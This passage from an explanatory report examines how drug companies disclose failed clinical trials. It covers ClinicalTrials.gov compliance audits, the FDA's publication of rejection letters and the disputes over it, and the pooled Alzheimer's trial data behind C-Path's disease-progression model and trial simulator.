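The first large audit was *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, by Monique Anderson and colleagues (2015). The registry did not mark which trials the 2007 law covered, so they wrote an algorithm to pick out 13,327 likely ones that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Sponsors had posted results within a year for 13.4% of them, and for 38.3% by September 2013. The researchers also checked a sample by hand and estimated that 45% of the industry-funded trials were not required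 to report results, so companies' true compliance rate was higher than it looked.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) repeated the exercise under the final rule in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. They followed 4,209 trials whose results fell due between March 2018 and September 2019, allowing for certificates of delay. Sponsors reported on time for 40.9% of the trials, and the typical sponsor was about two months late.

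The latest figure is from the FDA (2026), which found no results for 29.6% of trials that were past their deadline and highly likely to fall under the rule. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some of these sponsors may have submitted results that had not yet passed the National Library of Medicine's quality checks.

| Audit | Trials | Results within a year | Any results by the audit date |
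|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Ended 2008–2012 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues | Due 2018–2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA | All overdue in 2026 | Not given | 70.4% |

Reporting has clearly improved, but the table exaggerates the trend. Anderson's team included many trials with no duty to report, and the FDA's analysis gave some sponsors years longer to catch up. The FDA has not published its method in detail, and its figure covers universities and device makers as well as drug companies.

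To avoid repeating each other's failures, companies mainly need the results of unsuccessful trials. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether company-run phase II trials had public results two years after completion. After the final rule, the share that did rose from 85% to 92% among successful trials and from 60% to 75% among unsuccessful ones, a group that includes inconclusive trials and those that stopped early. The rule narrowed the gap, but a quarter of unsuccessful trials still had no public results after two years. Under the rule, companies also released the results of many unsuccessful trials right around the one-year deadline, while those of successful trials came out earlier.

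FDA Commissioner Marty Makary says companies are suppressing unfavourable results and mentions their share prices as a motive. Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who work on these cases, say in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* that in their experience most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or confusion about who is responsible, and that sometimes the sponsor no longer exists. Because a company with a failed drug is more likely to lay off its staff or close, their account could also explain part of the gap that Cunningham and colleagues found, but it does not explain why companies wait until the deadline to report bad results.

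Studies disagree about how competition affects compliance. UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored* summarises research in which sponsors were especially likely to ignore the duty to report for drugs in competitive markets. It also reports that companies disclosed less than public institutions, although both of the early audits found that companies did better. A Dutch and British study described in Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025) found that competition made companies comply sooner but also change their trials' stated objectives more. Rivals would then get the record earlier but find it harder to interpret.

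### Enforcement

The FDA usually starts with a pre-notice, a letter asking the sponsor to fix the problem. If the sponsor does not, the agency can issue a public notice of noncompliance. The fine can be up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each further day if the sponsor has still not complied 30 days after the notice, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026). The government can also withhold research grants.

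By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight notices of noncompliance since 2021, and it had not fined anyone. The March reminders, which asked for voluntary compliance, are an earlier step than a pre-notice. The FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* still listed eight notices and no fines in July 2026. Two of the eight notices went to individual doctors, one to a foundation and five to companies, none of which was a large drug company.

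In the invented example at the start, firm A expected to lose $5 million by telling its rival about a dead end. A fine of $10,000 a day would take about 500 days to add up to that much, so even a regulator that always collected the fine would not make prompt disclosure profitable for A. Yet reporting improved after 2017 without any fines. Large companies have other good reasons to comply. They must certify that they have met the registry's requirements when they apply for approval of a drug, and they will need the FDA's goodwill for the next one. A small company whose only drug has failed has much less to lose by not reporting.

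McDermott also points to pressure from investors. A company that talks up its drugs while withholding bad trial results may face a securities fraud claim, and a buyer that finds the failed trial in the registry may lower its bid.

### European and British rules

The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, requires a summary of results and a version for the general public within a year of the end of the trial. It covers phase I, though sponsors can defer publication for early trials. The year starts at the end of the whole trial, which may be months after the last measurement of the main outcome, so the EU deadline can fall later than the American one. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2018) found results for 49.5% of the trials that were due to report under the older European guidelines. Companies had reported 68% of theirs and other sponsors 11%.

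The UK introduced similar legal duties on 28 April 2026. Sponsors must register a trial in a public registry, publish a summary of results within 12 months of its end, and offer the findings to participants. The rules also cover phase I trials and let sponsors request a deferral. It is too early for evidence on compliance. For competitors, the main benefit of both systems is a record of some early failures that American law lets companies keep private.

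### Research choices after the 2007 law

Two studies use changes in US law as natural experiments, comparing companies that a new rule affected more with those it affected less. In the first, Hsu and colleagues studied the 2007 law by following about 6,500 drug projects from 2002 to 2012.

The comparison relies on the medical journals' 2004 policy, which had already led many academic researchers to disclose their trials because they need to publish. The 2007 law therefore changed little for diseases that academics studied heavily, and more for diseases where companies ran nearly all the trials. If disclosure matters, companies' behaviour should have shifted most in the second group.

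Companies' decisions about which projects to start and suspend shifted slightly after the law. On average, companies suspended 11% of projects a year. Where the share of company-run projects in a disease was one standard deviation higher, the suspension rate rose after the law by roughly half a percentage point, or about 5% of that average. Starts of phase II and III projects fell by 6.5%. The raw increase in the suspension rate over time was much larger, at nine percentage points, but the financial crisis happened in the same years.

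The best evidence that companies were learning is how they responded to rivals in the same disease and phase. Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend its project in the year after its rivals suspended theirs, as one would expect if it saw less competition as a reason to continue. After the law, it became more likely to suspend. The change came from companies with few recent successes, and they responded mainly to failures at companies with good records.

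It is less clear that companies learned from the registry. Until 2017 the law exempted drugs that the FDA had never approved, although Hsu and colleagues treat it as forcing companies to publish successes and failures alike. The failures that companies could read about there in those years were either posted voluntarily or involved new uses of existing drugs. Hsu and colleagues estimate that sponsors submitted detailed results for about 70% of trials after the law, while the 2015 audit found 38%. Companies may also have relied more on press releases and conferences as public interest in trial results grew.

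Safer drugs may have offset some or all of the estimated 7.6 million lost years of healthy life. Hsu and colleagues associate the improvement in drug safety, measured by reports of serious side effects, with an 8.76% reduction in lost healthy years for the diseases that benefited. The loss from fewer drugs was 8.27% by the same kind of comparison. Both figures are too rough to say which effect was larger.

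### Research choices after the 2017 rule

The final rule is a better test for failed drugs because it was the first to cover them. Cunningham and colleagues compared trials before and after 2017 and found that companies had slowed down. The median phase II trial took about 900 days after the rule, up from about 700. The share of phase I trials followed within a year by another trial of the same drug fell from almost 70% to under 50%. Phase II cancer trials had an average of fewer than four hospitals and clinics taking part after two years, down from about eight before the rule.

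They argue that companies were waiting to see each other's results. Their model has two firms and two periods. In an example with invented figures, a trial costs $50 million, a successful drug is worth $300 million, and a firm thinks its drug has a 30% chance of success. Starting now is worth 0.30 × 300 − 50 = $40 million.

A rival is already testing a similar drug. There is a 55% chance that the two drugs share the same fate, and otherwise their results are independent. If the rival succeeds, the firm's own chance rises to 68.5%, and its trial is worth $155.5 million. If the rival fails, the chance falls to 13.5%, and the trial is not worth running. Let α be the probability that the firm sees the rival's result one period later, and suppose that a delay of one period costs 10% of the value. The value of waiting, in millions of dollars, is:

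0.9 × [α × 0.30 × 155.5 + (1 − α) × 40]

Before the rule, the share of failed trials with public results, α, is 60%, so waiting is worth $39.6 million and the firm starts at once. After the rule, α is 75%, so waiting is worth $40.5 million and the firm holds back. The numbers were chosen to put the firm close to the tipping point. With less similar drugs or a costlier delay, it would start at once in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues prove that full disclosure can be worse for society than partial disclosure if patients would gain enough from getting a drug sooner.

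Two findings support their explanation. After the rule, universities and other non-commercial sponsors went from reporting around 20% of their results within two years to around 60%, but their trials slowed only slightly. This suggests that paperwork was not what delayed companies. Cunningham and colleagues also counted, for each cancer trial, the related trials that had finished but not yet reported results. Before 2017 this number made no clear difference, but afterwards companies took longer to finish trials with more related results pending and ran them at fewer sites.

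The slowdown may have other causes. It began to show in 2015 and 2016, after the government had proposed the rule but before it took effect, so companies may have anticipated the rule, or something else may have been responsible. In those years companies launched a great many trials of cancer immunotherapies, and patients became harder to recruit. A crowded field would have both more unreported trials and slower recruitment. The pattern remained when Cunningham and colleagues adjusted for the number of trials that had started and finished, and when they cut off the data at March 2020 to exclude the pandemic. That makes crowding a less likely explanation, but no comparison of industry trials before and after a single date can rule it out.

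Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with Krieger's view that companies find waiting too expensive, though his data end in 2014, before the rule. Wang's finding that companies started more trials after the change can fit their conclusion, since a company can start more trials and still run each one more slowly.

### Has the registry reduced duplicated failure?

Nobody has counted how many repeated failures the registry prevented. The nearest evidence is another result from Cunningham and colleagues, who tracked how often companies started trials as results from related drugs came out. Failed phase II trials of drugs that acted in the same way made a company less likely to start one, and successes made it more likely. For drugs that only treated similar diseases, failures made a company more likely to start a trial and successes made it less likely. This matches what Krieger found about technology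 and competition, but it covers the whole period and does not isolate the effect of the rule. The size of the estimate is also doubtful. When the number of failures was one standard deviation higher, the monthly chance of starting a phase II trial fell by 1.17 percentage points, which is more than the average monthly chance of about 1%.

Some of the slowdown may be useful. A company that waits for a rival's result, learns that the target is bad and cancels its own trial has avoided repeating a failure. If it learns that the target is good, it has only delayed a useful drug. Neither study can separate these cases, or show how many of the cancelled projects were sensible second attempts at a target that one weak trial had failed to settle. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that legal disclosure changes what rivals do. Whether the benefit of fewer wasted trials outweighs the harm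 from delays and abandoned ideas is still unknown.

### What a rival would still need to know

A registry record contains some of the information a rival needs to decide how much weight to give a failed trial. The number of patients and the spread of the results show whether the trial was large enough to detect a useful benefit. The protocol gives the dose and the type of patient.

A rival also needs to know whether the drug reached its target and acted on it. Sponsors must post results only for primary and secondary outcomes, so a company can withhold a measurement of the drug's effect on the target if it treated that measurement as exploratory. A trial that tested the target well and one whose drug never reached it could therefore leave almost identical records.

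The registry has a field for the reason a trial stopped, but a sponsor must give "a brief explanation" only when a trial ends before its planned completion. A sponsor can write that it made a business decision. If a trial runs to the end and fails, the sponsor has nothing to enter in this field. Each record also covers only one trial, so the sponsor need not mention there that it has dropped the drug, closed the whole programme, or found a problem in animals that made the trial hopeless.

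Without patient-level data, rivals cannot check whether the drug harmed one type of patient and helped another. They also cannot combine the records of several failed trials, as the companies that tested BACE inhibitors needed to do.

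## The FDA's published rejection letters

A registry record gives a rival the results of a trial but no expert opinion on what went wrong. The FDA provides one whenever it turns down an application, in a complete response letter telling the company why it will not approve the drug as submitted. By then FDA staff have examined the whole application, which normally includes the patient-level data that ClinicalTrials.gov lacks.

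### What a rival can find in a letter

In its rejection letters, the FDA lists the specific deficiencies its reviewers found and may recommend ways to fix them, according to *Complete Response Letters*, the page that introduces its public database. Most deficiencies concern safety, efficacy or manufacturing. A rival could learn from a letter that the FDA distrusts a certain way of measuring benefit, or that the drug was acceptable but the factory was not.

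| | Registry record | Complete response letter |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The company | The FDA |
| Covers | One trial | The whole application |
| Figures | All primary and secondary outcomes | Only those the FDA chooses to discuss |
| Reason for failure | A brief note, and only if the trial stopped early | A detailed list |
| Drugs covered | Most drugs in phase II or III trials with a US link | Only drugs whose makers applied for approval |

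The last row matters most to the problem of companies repeating each other's failures. A company that gives up after a bad phase II or III trial never applies for approval, so most dead ends never lead to a letter. None of the BACE inhibitors led to one. A letter also isn't final, because the company can fix the problems and apply again.

A rejection letter also ends the delay in reporting trial results that a certificate allows, so if the FDA published the letter, a rival could read the reviewers' criticisms and the trial's results at about the same time.

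### Why the FDA kept the letters confidential

The FDA long treated every part of an unapproved application as confidential, according to *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025), a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter. FDA regulations keep even an application's existence confidential unless the company has already made it public. A company could therefore receive a rejection letter, fix the problems and apply again without its competitors knowing.

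*Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) explains that when the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must post its review documents within 30 days, including any earlier complete response letters. Competitors could therefore read the FDA's criticisms of a drug only if it was eventually approved.

In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing each rejection letter when the agency sent it, but companies objected and the FDA did not act. Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, recounts this in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. He says Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, favoured publication but decided against it, and afterwards blamed a lack of staff to redact the letters rather than industry's objections. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*, Elizabeth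 Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, says legal concerns were part of the reason the agency did not publish the letters during her time there.

### How much companies left out

Companies could describe their own letters in public, but only the FDA could check whether they did so fully. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA published a comparison of 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Of these letters, 48 were for conventional drugs and 13 were for biologics (drugs made from living cells). The researchers split each letter into separate statements and looked for matching statements in the company's press release.

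The letters contained 687 reasons for not approving the drugs, and the companies' announcements mentioned 93 of them, or 14%. Companies left out 85% of the concerns about safety and efficacy. When the FDA asked for a new trial to test safety or efficacy, companies left out the request about 40% of the time. For 11 letters, the company issued no press release. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

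The 14% figure counts minor requests and fatal flaws equally, so it probably makes companies look more secretive than they were. The figure for new trials is a better guide, because a request for one means the FDA found the existing evidence inadequate. A rival relying on press releases would have missed about two in five of these requests. The study did not look at whether any rival repeated a mistake as a result. Lurie went on to lead CSPI (2026), a consumer group that campaigns for the release of the letters.

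### Publication, pause and resumption

On 10 July 2025, the FDA under Commissioner Marty Makary published more than 200 rejection letters, dated 2020 to 2024, for drugs it had since approved. The FDA said that companies kept making similar mistakes because they did not share what they learned from rejections, but it gave no figures. Wicks and Butler pointed out that most of the letters were already public.

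The next batch was more useful to competitors. On 4 September 2025, the agency released 89 letters for applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. The date comes from Ropes & Gray's *FDA Makes Good on Promise to Publish CRLs for Unapproved Drugs* (2025), which uses the industry's abbreviation for these letters. The FDA said it would publish new letters promptly after sending them and add older ones for withdrawn or abandoned applications. It would remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information but leave in the companies' names.

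On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. It argued that the agency should stop publishing the letters, or at least warn each company first and give it ten days to object. The FDA stopped posting new letters that month without announcing it. The health department confirmed the pause in July, when Fierce Biotech asked.

Days later, on 10 July, the FDA posted 14 more letters, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*. The oldest was dated 23 April, so competitors saw it eleven weeks later. The department then told Fierce Biotech that the pause was over and the FDA had been strengthening its redaction process.

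The FDA also planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would give the commissioner more freedom to release letters. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, warned in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* that agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years. On 2 October the FDA listed the letters first in a plan called *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). But on 12 November Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that releases seemed to have stopped again, four months after they resumed. The proposed rule does not seem to have been published by the end of November. Makary, the policy's main champion, had left the agency in May.

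### What a rival could learn about elamipretide

One of the letters that Covington complained about went to Stealth BioTherapeutics. Its drug elamipretide treats Barth syndrome, a rare inherited disease that weakens the heart and muscles. The FDA would not approve the drug on the evidence submitted, but the agency said it would consider the strength of the muscles that straighten the knee as a possible basis for accelerated approval, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Streamlined Drug Approval Packages Shine Less Light On Sponsor Interactions*. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on early evidence that probably predicts a benefit, which the company must then confirm.

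A company with a similar drug for the same disease could draw several lessons:

- The evidence that Stealth submitted was not enough for ordinary approval, so a similar application would probably fail too.
- A new trial should measure knee strength from the start and include enough patients to detect a change in it.
- The FDA still saw a possible route to approval, so the rejection did not make this type of drug a dead end.

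The FDA had agreed only to consider the measure and might not accept it for a different molecule. A rival would also need the trial's results to judge how well elamipretide worked.

The company's chief executive, Reenie McCarthy, publicly discussed the knee-strength proposal and said that learning of it through a rejection letter was confusing and inefficient, so rivals could have heard about it without the database. The FDA gave elamipretide accelerated approval in September 2025. In this case the letter was most useful as advice on how to get a drug approved, which is why some companies do not want competitors to read theirs.

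### Whether publication breaks the FDA's own rules

Jungman says that publishing letters about applications the company had never disclosed is "just not legal". The September 2025 batch included roughly two dozen of these, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics*. By April 2026 Covington had counted at least 36 among the 127 letters for unapproved drugs. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) summarises other arguments against publication, including that the FDA changed a long-standing policy without properly explaining why or considering companies that had relied on it.

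The FDA replies that freedom of information law and its own disclosure regulations allow it to publish the letters after removing confidential material. It also plans a rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and in April 2026 Makary asked Congress for explicit permission to release the letters' contents. Dickos told BioSpace that the request to Congress sounded like an admission that the current policy is legally weak. He also doubted that the rule would settle which details the FDA may publish.

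The objection is strong for the 36 or more applications that companies had kept secret. For the rest, whose existence was already known, the dispute is over how much detail the FDA should remove. No company had sued by late April 2026. Dickos and Butler note that a public lawsuit would make it hard for a company to keep its application secret.

### Whether the letters give away commercial secrets

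Covington says that in almost half of the letters the FDA left the substantive deficiencies unredacted, and that four of them contained detailed clinical information of great value to competitors. It claims that the letter to Immedica Pharma gave rivals a "roadmap" to approval. It also argues that if the letters help other developers avoid "blind alleys", as the FDA says, they give competitors a shortcut that the applicant paid for.

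Supporters of publishing the letters can accept that rivals benefit, since that is part of the purpose. If the applicant is still trying to get the drug approved, competitors can use the FDA's advice to catch up. A company that has abandoned the drug has less to lose, although it may be working on another drug for the same disease.

Releasing letters only for withdrawn or abandoned applications would therefore give competitors most of the information about dead ends and do less harm to companies still seeking approval. Companies might then leave failed applications open to keep their letters private, but US rules limit this. The FDA can treat an application as withdrawn if the company takes no action for a year, though the company can ask for more time.

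Arnold & Porter also warns that companies must now assume that anything they tell the FDA could become public through a letter. If that makes them less candid, the FDA's reviews could suffer. The letters also give only the FDA's side. Capricor Therapeutics, whose cell therapy for a muscle disease the FDA had rejected, complained that the agency published its letter without warning and had misread its efficacy data. A rival that took the letter at face value might abandon a sound approach. Advance notice would give companies time to prepare a public reply, but also time to ask a court to block the release.

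### Whether investors benefit most

Makary named investors and shareholders among those who would benefit from the published letters. *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump* (BioSpace, 2025) reported that some experts questioned whether it was the FDA's job to help investors in this way. It also quoted Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, who called the response from investors "unanimously positive".

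Companies now disclose more about their rejections, according to analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. A company that expects the FDA to publish its letter has little to gain from a misleading press release. More informative press releases can help competitors as well as investors, since both read them. But the evidence that companies disclose more comes only from the impressions of people who follow the industry. Now that many letters are public, anyone could repeat the BMJ comparison to see whether announcements have improved.

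Nobody has yet measured whether publishing the letters has led companies to repeat fewer of each other's failures. Measuring this soon would be hard because by July 2026 the FDA had published only about 140 letters for unapproved drugs, and companies could not count on it to publish the next one.

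## Pooled trial data in Alzheimer's disease

Since 2010, drug companies have put patient records from many of their Alzheimer's trials into one database at the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit in Tucson, Arizona. C-Path acts as a trusted intermediary, a neutral body that holds rivals' data and controls what each may see. Neither the registry nor the FDA's letters let companies combine patient records from their failed trials.

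### How C-Path brought the companies together

C-Path formed the Coalition Against Major Diseases in 2008 with a health policy centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to *Alzheimer's disease patient groups derived from a multivariate analysis*, a study that used the database, the coalition brought together drug companies, patient groups, academic scientists, two US research institutes, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). C-Path now calls the coalition Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease.

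At a Washington meeting in November 2010, Steve Broadbent of C-Path recalled that six companies had expressed interest in sharing data by late 2009, but nobody knew whether they would do the work (Alzforum, *DC: Shared Pain Is Lessened*). C-Path had launched the database that June, announcing records of more than 4,000 patients from 11 trials. A speaker at the meeting gave lower figures, 3,600 patients from nine trials, and named the contributors as Abbott, AstraZeneca, GSK, Johnson & Johnson, Pfizer and Sanofi-Aventis.

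Each company had recorded its trials in its own way, so C-Path needed a common format to combine the data. It worked with CDISC, a non-profit that sets data standards, to write one for Alzheimer's disease. The format specifies where each kind of information goes and what to call it, from a patient's age and medicines to the answer to each question on a memory test. Scientists at each company then converted their own data. The FDA already favoured CDISC's formats, so the work was also useful outside the database.

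Companies had other reasons to take part. The regulators were involved throughout, and Alzforum noted that a company working alone would not get this kind of advice from them. A Pfizer scientist said sharing could also help with recruitment, because a company could promise patients that their records would be useful even if its drug failed.

The database had grown to 24 trials and about 6,500 patients by the mid-2010s. It now holds records of 12,811 patients from 36 trials, according to C-Path's *Critical Path For Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Database*, though the same page lists 42 studies with about 16,400 participants. Three of the 42 are extension studies, which re-enrolled patients from earlier trials, but this explains only part of the difference.

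### Who can see what

Members of the coalition can use the whole database. Outside researchers must apply and show that they are qualified. C-Path removes anything that would identify a patient, and its agreements with contributors require it to hide which trial each record came from. Users therefore don't get trial protocols or the exact names of experimental drugs. They can still work out some features of a trial from the records, such as how long it lasted and how ill the patients were when they joined.

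A company can use the data without contributing any, either by joining or by applying as an outsider, so access alone gives it little reason to contribute. Sivakumaran, Priest and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Consortium*, say that companies share because the consortium has a record of turning their data into tools that regulators accept. Sivakumaran and colleagues work with the consortium, so they have an interest in saying this, but their explanation fits what companies said in 2010.

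### Mostly control arms

In a clinical trial, the control arm receives a placebo or the standard treatment, and the treatment arm receives the experimental drug. Companies have mostly given C-Path data from their control arms, so the database shows how Alzheimer's disease progresses but contains little evidence about why drugs failed.

The database has 1,072 patients from Lilly's largest trial of solanezumab, the same number that received the placebo. At the 2010 meeting, the coalition's director said that Lilly had promised data on semagacestat, another failed Alzheimer's drug, but C-Path's current list does not include those trials.

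Lundbeck is one exception. It evidently shared its treatment arms too, because the list includes all 2,525 patients from three trials of its drug idalopirdine, which failed in all three. C-Path describes the treatment-arm data as limited, and a user could not learn much from them without the drug's name or dose. Novartis and Amgen's is the only large BACE inhibitor programme on the list.

### Why companies share one and not the other

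A company loses far less by sharing its control arm data than by telling a rival about a dead end, because the control records contain nothing about its own drug. The rival learns how quickly untreated patients decline, which helps every company in the field about equally. A company that contributes data on 500 control patients gets data on thousands, more than it could afford to follow alone.

Data from treatment arms could help a rival and hurt the contributor. They could show that a low dose had no effect, that a certain side effect appeared in the third month, or that one group of patients seemed to benefit, and a competitor with a similar molecule could use this to run a better trial. The contributor may also hope to revive the drug, sell it, or test a related one. When the project began, Adams reported in *Pharma pools trial data for brain disorder research* that companies would withhold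 commercially sensitive information and exchange placebo data to avoid duplicating effort.

Control arms are also easier to combine. The Flinn Foundation's *C-Path consortium unveils online trove of Alzheimer's research data* pointed out at the launch that patients on a placebo in one trial are roughly comparable with those in another. Patients who took 20 different drugs are not comparable, so to interpret their records a researcher needs each drug's name, dose and target, which are the details a company most wants to keep from its rivals.

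Alzforum used semagacestat to illustrate the possible harm of not sharing trial data. The drug blocked gamma-secretase, another enzyme involved in making amyloid, and Lilly stopped its two large trials in 2010 after patients on it got worse. Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb had already dropped drugs of the same type after testing them in people. Lilly knew this, but could not analyse their data. Alzforum suggested, as a hypothetical, that with the data Lilly might have cancelled semagacestat or designed the trials differently. Nobody has shown that the earlier results would have predicted the harm.

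### From control arms to a model of the disease

C-Path used the data mainly to build a mathematical model of how patients decline. *The Future Is Now* (Romero, Ito and colleagues, 2015) describes how the coalition developed the model from data on 3,179 control patients in the database, together with other data.

The model predicts a patient's score on the ADAS-Cog, a test of memory and thinking that runs from 0 to 70, with higher scores meaning worse impairment. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 70, so a straight line would eventually give impossible values. The model uses an S-shaped curve instead. If S is the score at time t, then:

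ln[(S/70) / (1 − S/70)] = a + b × t

Here a sets the patient's starting score and b sets how fast the disease progresses. For a patient who starts at 21 with b = 0.32 a year, the left side starts at ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 and rises to −0.37 after 18 months, which gives a score of about 28.6.

The coalition then adjusted the curve for what happens in a real trial:

1. Patients differ. Carriers of a gene variant called APOE4 declined faster than others, and younger patients declined faster than older ones, so the model changes b accordingly.
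2. Patients on a placebo often improve for a while and then return to their earlier course. The model adds a temporary benefit that rises and fades.
3. Some patients leave the trial early, and the chance of this changes over time. The control-arm records showed how often it happens and when.
4. The drug may do something. A drug that only relieves symptoms moves the whole curve down without changing b, so the gap between the treated and untreated groups stops growing. A drug that slows the disease lowers b, and the gap keeps growing.

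The last step required treatment-arm data, which the database lacked, so the coalition used averages from 73 published trials with about 20,000 patients. Those trials tested drugs that relieve symptoms. At the time no drug had been shown to slow the disease, and the FDA and the modellers therefore had to agree on what such an effect would look like. In the example, a drug that halved b would leave the patient at about 24.7 after 18 months, four points better than without it. A drug that cut b by a fifth would help by only 1.6 points.

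### From the model to a trial simulator

A researcher can use the model to simulate a trial. She chooses the number of patients, the length of the trial and an assumed drug effect. The simulator creates patients, puts half on the drug, lets some drop out and gives each a score at every visit. It then runs the statistical test the real trial would use. Over many simulated trials, the share that detect the drug's effect estimates the trial's power, which is the chance that it will succeed if the drug works as assumed.

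Romero and colleagues report results for several designs:

| Assumed effect of the drug | Design | Patients per group | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieves symptoms, like the existing drug donepezil | 6 weeks on each treatment, with every patient trying both | 30 | 89% |
| Relieves symptoms, like donepezil | 12 weeks on drug or placebo | 75 | 82% |
| Slows progression by 50% | 18 months on drug or placebo | 400 | 85% |
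| Slows progression by 40% | 18 months on drug or placebo | 600 | 85% |
| Slows progression by 50% | 91 weeks, with the placebo group switching to the drug partway | 600 | 75% |

A delayed-start design can give better evidence that a drug slows the disease, because if it does, patients who start late should never fully catch up with those who started early. But this design needs more patients, and a company can find that out before it recruits any.

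Suppose a company can afford only 100 patients per group for an 18-month trial. Scaling down the figures in the table gives a power of about 32%, even if the drug halved the rate of decline. If the drug slowed decline by 20%, the trial would need roughly 2,400 patients per group to reach 85% power. A company that sees these numbers can enlarge the trial, choose a different design or spend the money elsewhere.

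This also affects what rivals learn if the trial fails, since failure in a low-powered trial is only weak evidence against the target. Companies cannot learn from the simulator that a rival's approach has failed, but those that use it well should run fewer trials whose failures are inconclusive.

The control data can also help a company interpret a failure. When a drug fails, its maker sometimes says that patients on the placebo declined too slowly for any benefit to show. Alzforum noted that a single trial's placebo group is often too small to support this claim, while the pooled data show how placebo groups usually behave. A company may also find that its failed drug seemed to help a subgroup, when that subgroup's placebo patients had declined unusually fast. Comparing those patients with the pool could keep the company from running another large trial based on a chance result.

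### What the regulators accepted

The coalition first met the FDA about the model in November 2009 and submitted the finished simulator in January 2013. On 12 June 2013 the FDA declared it "fit-for-purpose" for designing trials in mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. The agency uses this label for tools it has evaluated but cannot formally qualify because they keep changing, according to the FDA's *Drug Development Tools*.

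In its letter, the FDA (2013) said that companies could use the simulator to choose a trial's length, size, outcome measures and visit schedule, and could cite the results in discussions with the agency. Its reviewers had run the model on their own computers and reproduced the coalition's figures. They also asked each company to update the assumptions for its own drug, and warned that a simulation might not be the deciding factor in a trial's design.

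The EMA qualified the model a month later. Its *Qualification opinion of a novel data driven model of disease progression* (2013) limits the model to mild to moderate disease, the ADAS-Cog, and trials of up to two years. It also mentions comparing a trial's results with historical controls to avoid false positives, as in the subgroup example.

Klaus Romero, who co-led the project, made a stronger claim in Alzforum's *AD Trial Simulation Tool Receives Regulators' Blessings*, saying that the tool "ensures" that a failed trial fails because of the drug and not the design. The model cannot ensure this, because a company can enter an unrealistic drug effect and the model cannot detect that a dose was too low to reach the target.

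Companies have since moved much of their research to earlier stages of the disease, where the first simulator does not apply. C-Path now offers a second simulator for patients who do not yet have dementia. It uses a different scale and accounts for the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks as the disease advances.

### Shared measurements without any drug

The natural-history data in the first model came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which follows volunteers over many years. ADNI began in 2004 with partners including the US National Institute on Aging, 13 drug companies and two foundations, and has a total budget of more than $150 million, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*.

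ADNI shares brain scans, memory tests, genetic results and measurements from blood and spinal fluid. Researchers have used its data in more than 2,100 publications, according to *Mapping of Alzheimer's disease related data elements*. One of its main goals was to make results from different hospitals' scanners comparable, so that regulators would trust brain scans as evidence in drug trials.

ADNI tests no drugs, so it has no failures to share. Companies could easily support it because they all needed better measurements and didn't expect to profit from keeping a scanning method secret. C-Path's *Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease* describes a similar project in which Lilly, Biogen, Roche, Merck and others are working out how to compare scans of tau, another protein that builds up in the disease.

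### The A4 trial

A company and its partners can also release the full records of a failed drug. Lilly's solanezumab had already failed in people with dementia when the A4 trial tested it in people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. The trial enrolled 1,169 people and followed them for four and a half years. The results, published in 2023, showed that the drug had not helped.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for much of A4, along with Lilly and several charities. Jimenez-Maggiora, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Utility of Alzheimer's Disease Trial Data*, explain that NIH policy required the researchers to share their final data. The researchers planned to go further by releasing data in two stages, first a year after enrolment ended and then a year after the trial ended. Participants agreed to this when they joined.

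The first release, in December 2018, contained the measurements taken before participants received solanezumab or placebo. By 8 May 2024 researchers had made 1,506 requests for it, and the team had approved 1,382 of them. Jimenez-Maggiora and colleagues found 49 published papers that acknowledged the study.

Demand was strong, but the data in this release could not show why solanezumab failed. Nearly 88% of the approved requests came from universities and research institutes. Biotech companies made 81 and pharmaceutical companies 32, together about 8%. One company might share a download among many scientists, so the number of requests does not measure how much companies used the data.

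The second release followed in 2024 and covered both arms, according to slides by Jimenez-Maggiora. It has records of more than 103,000 visits, up from about 18,000 in the first. This let rivals compare treated and untreated patients in detail about a year after the trial ended. By May 2025 the team had approved 379 requests for these data.

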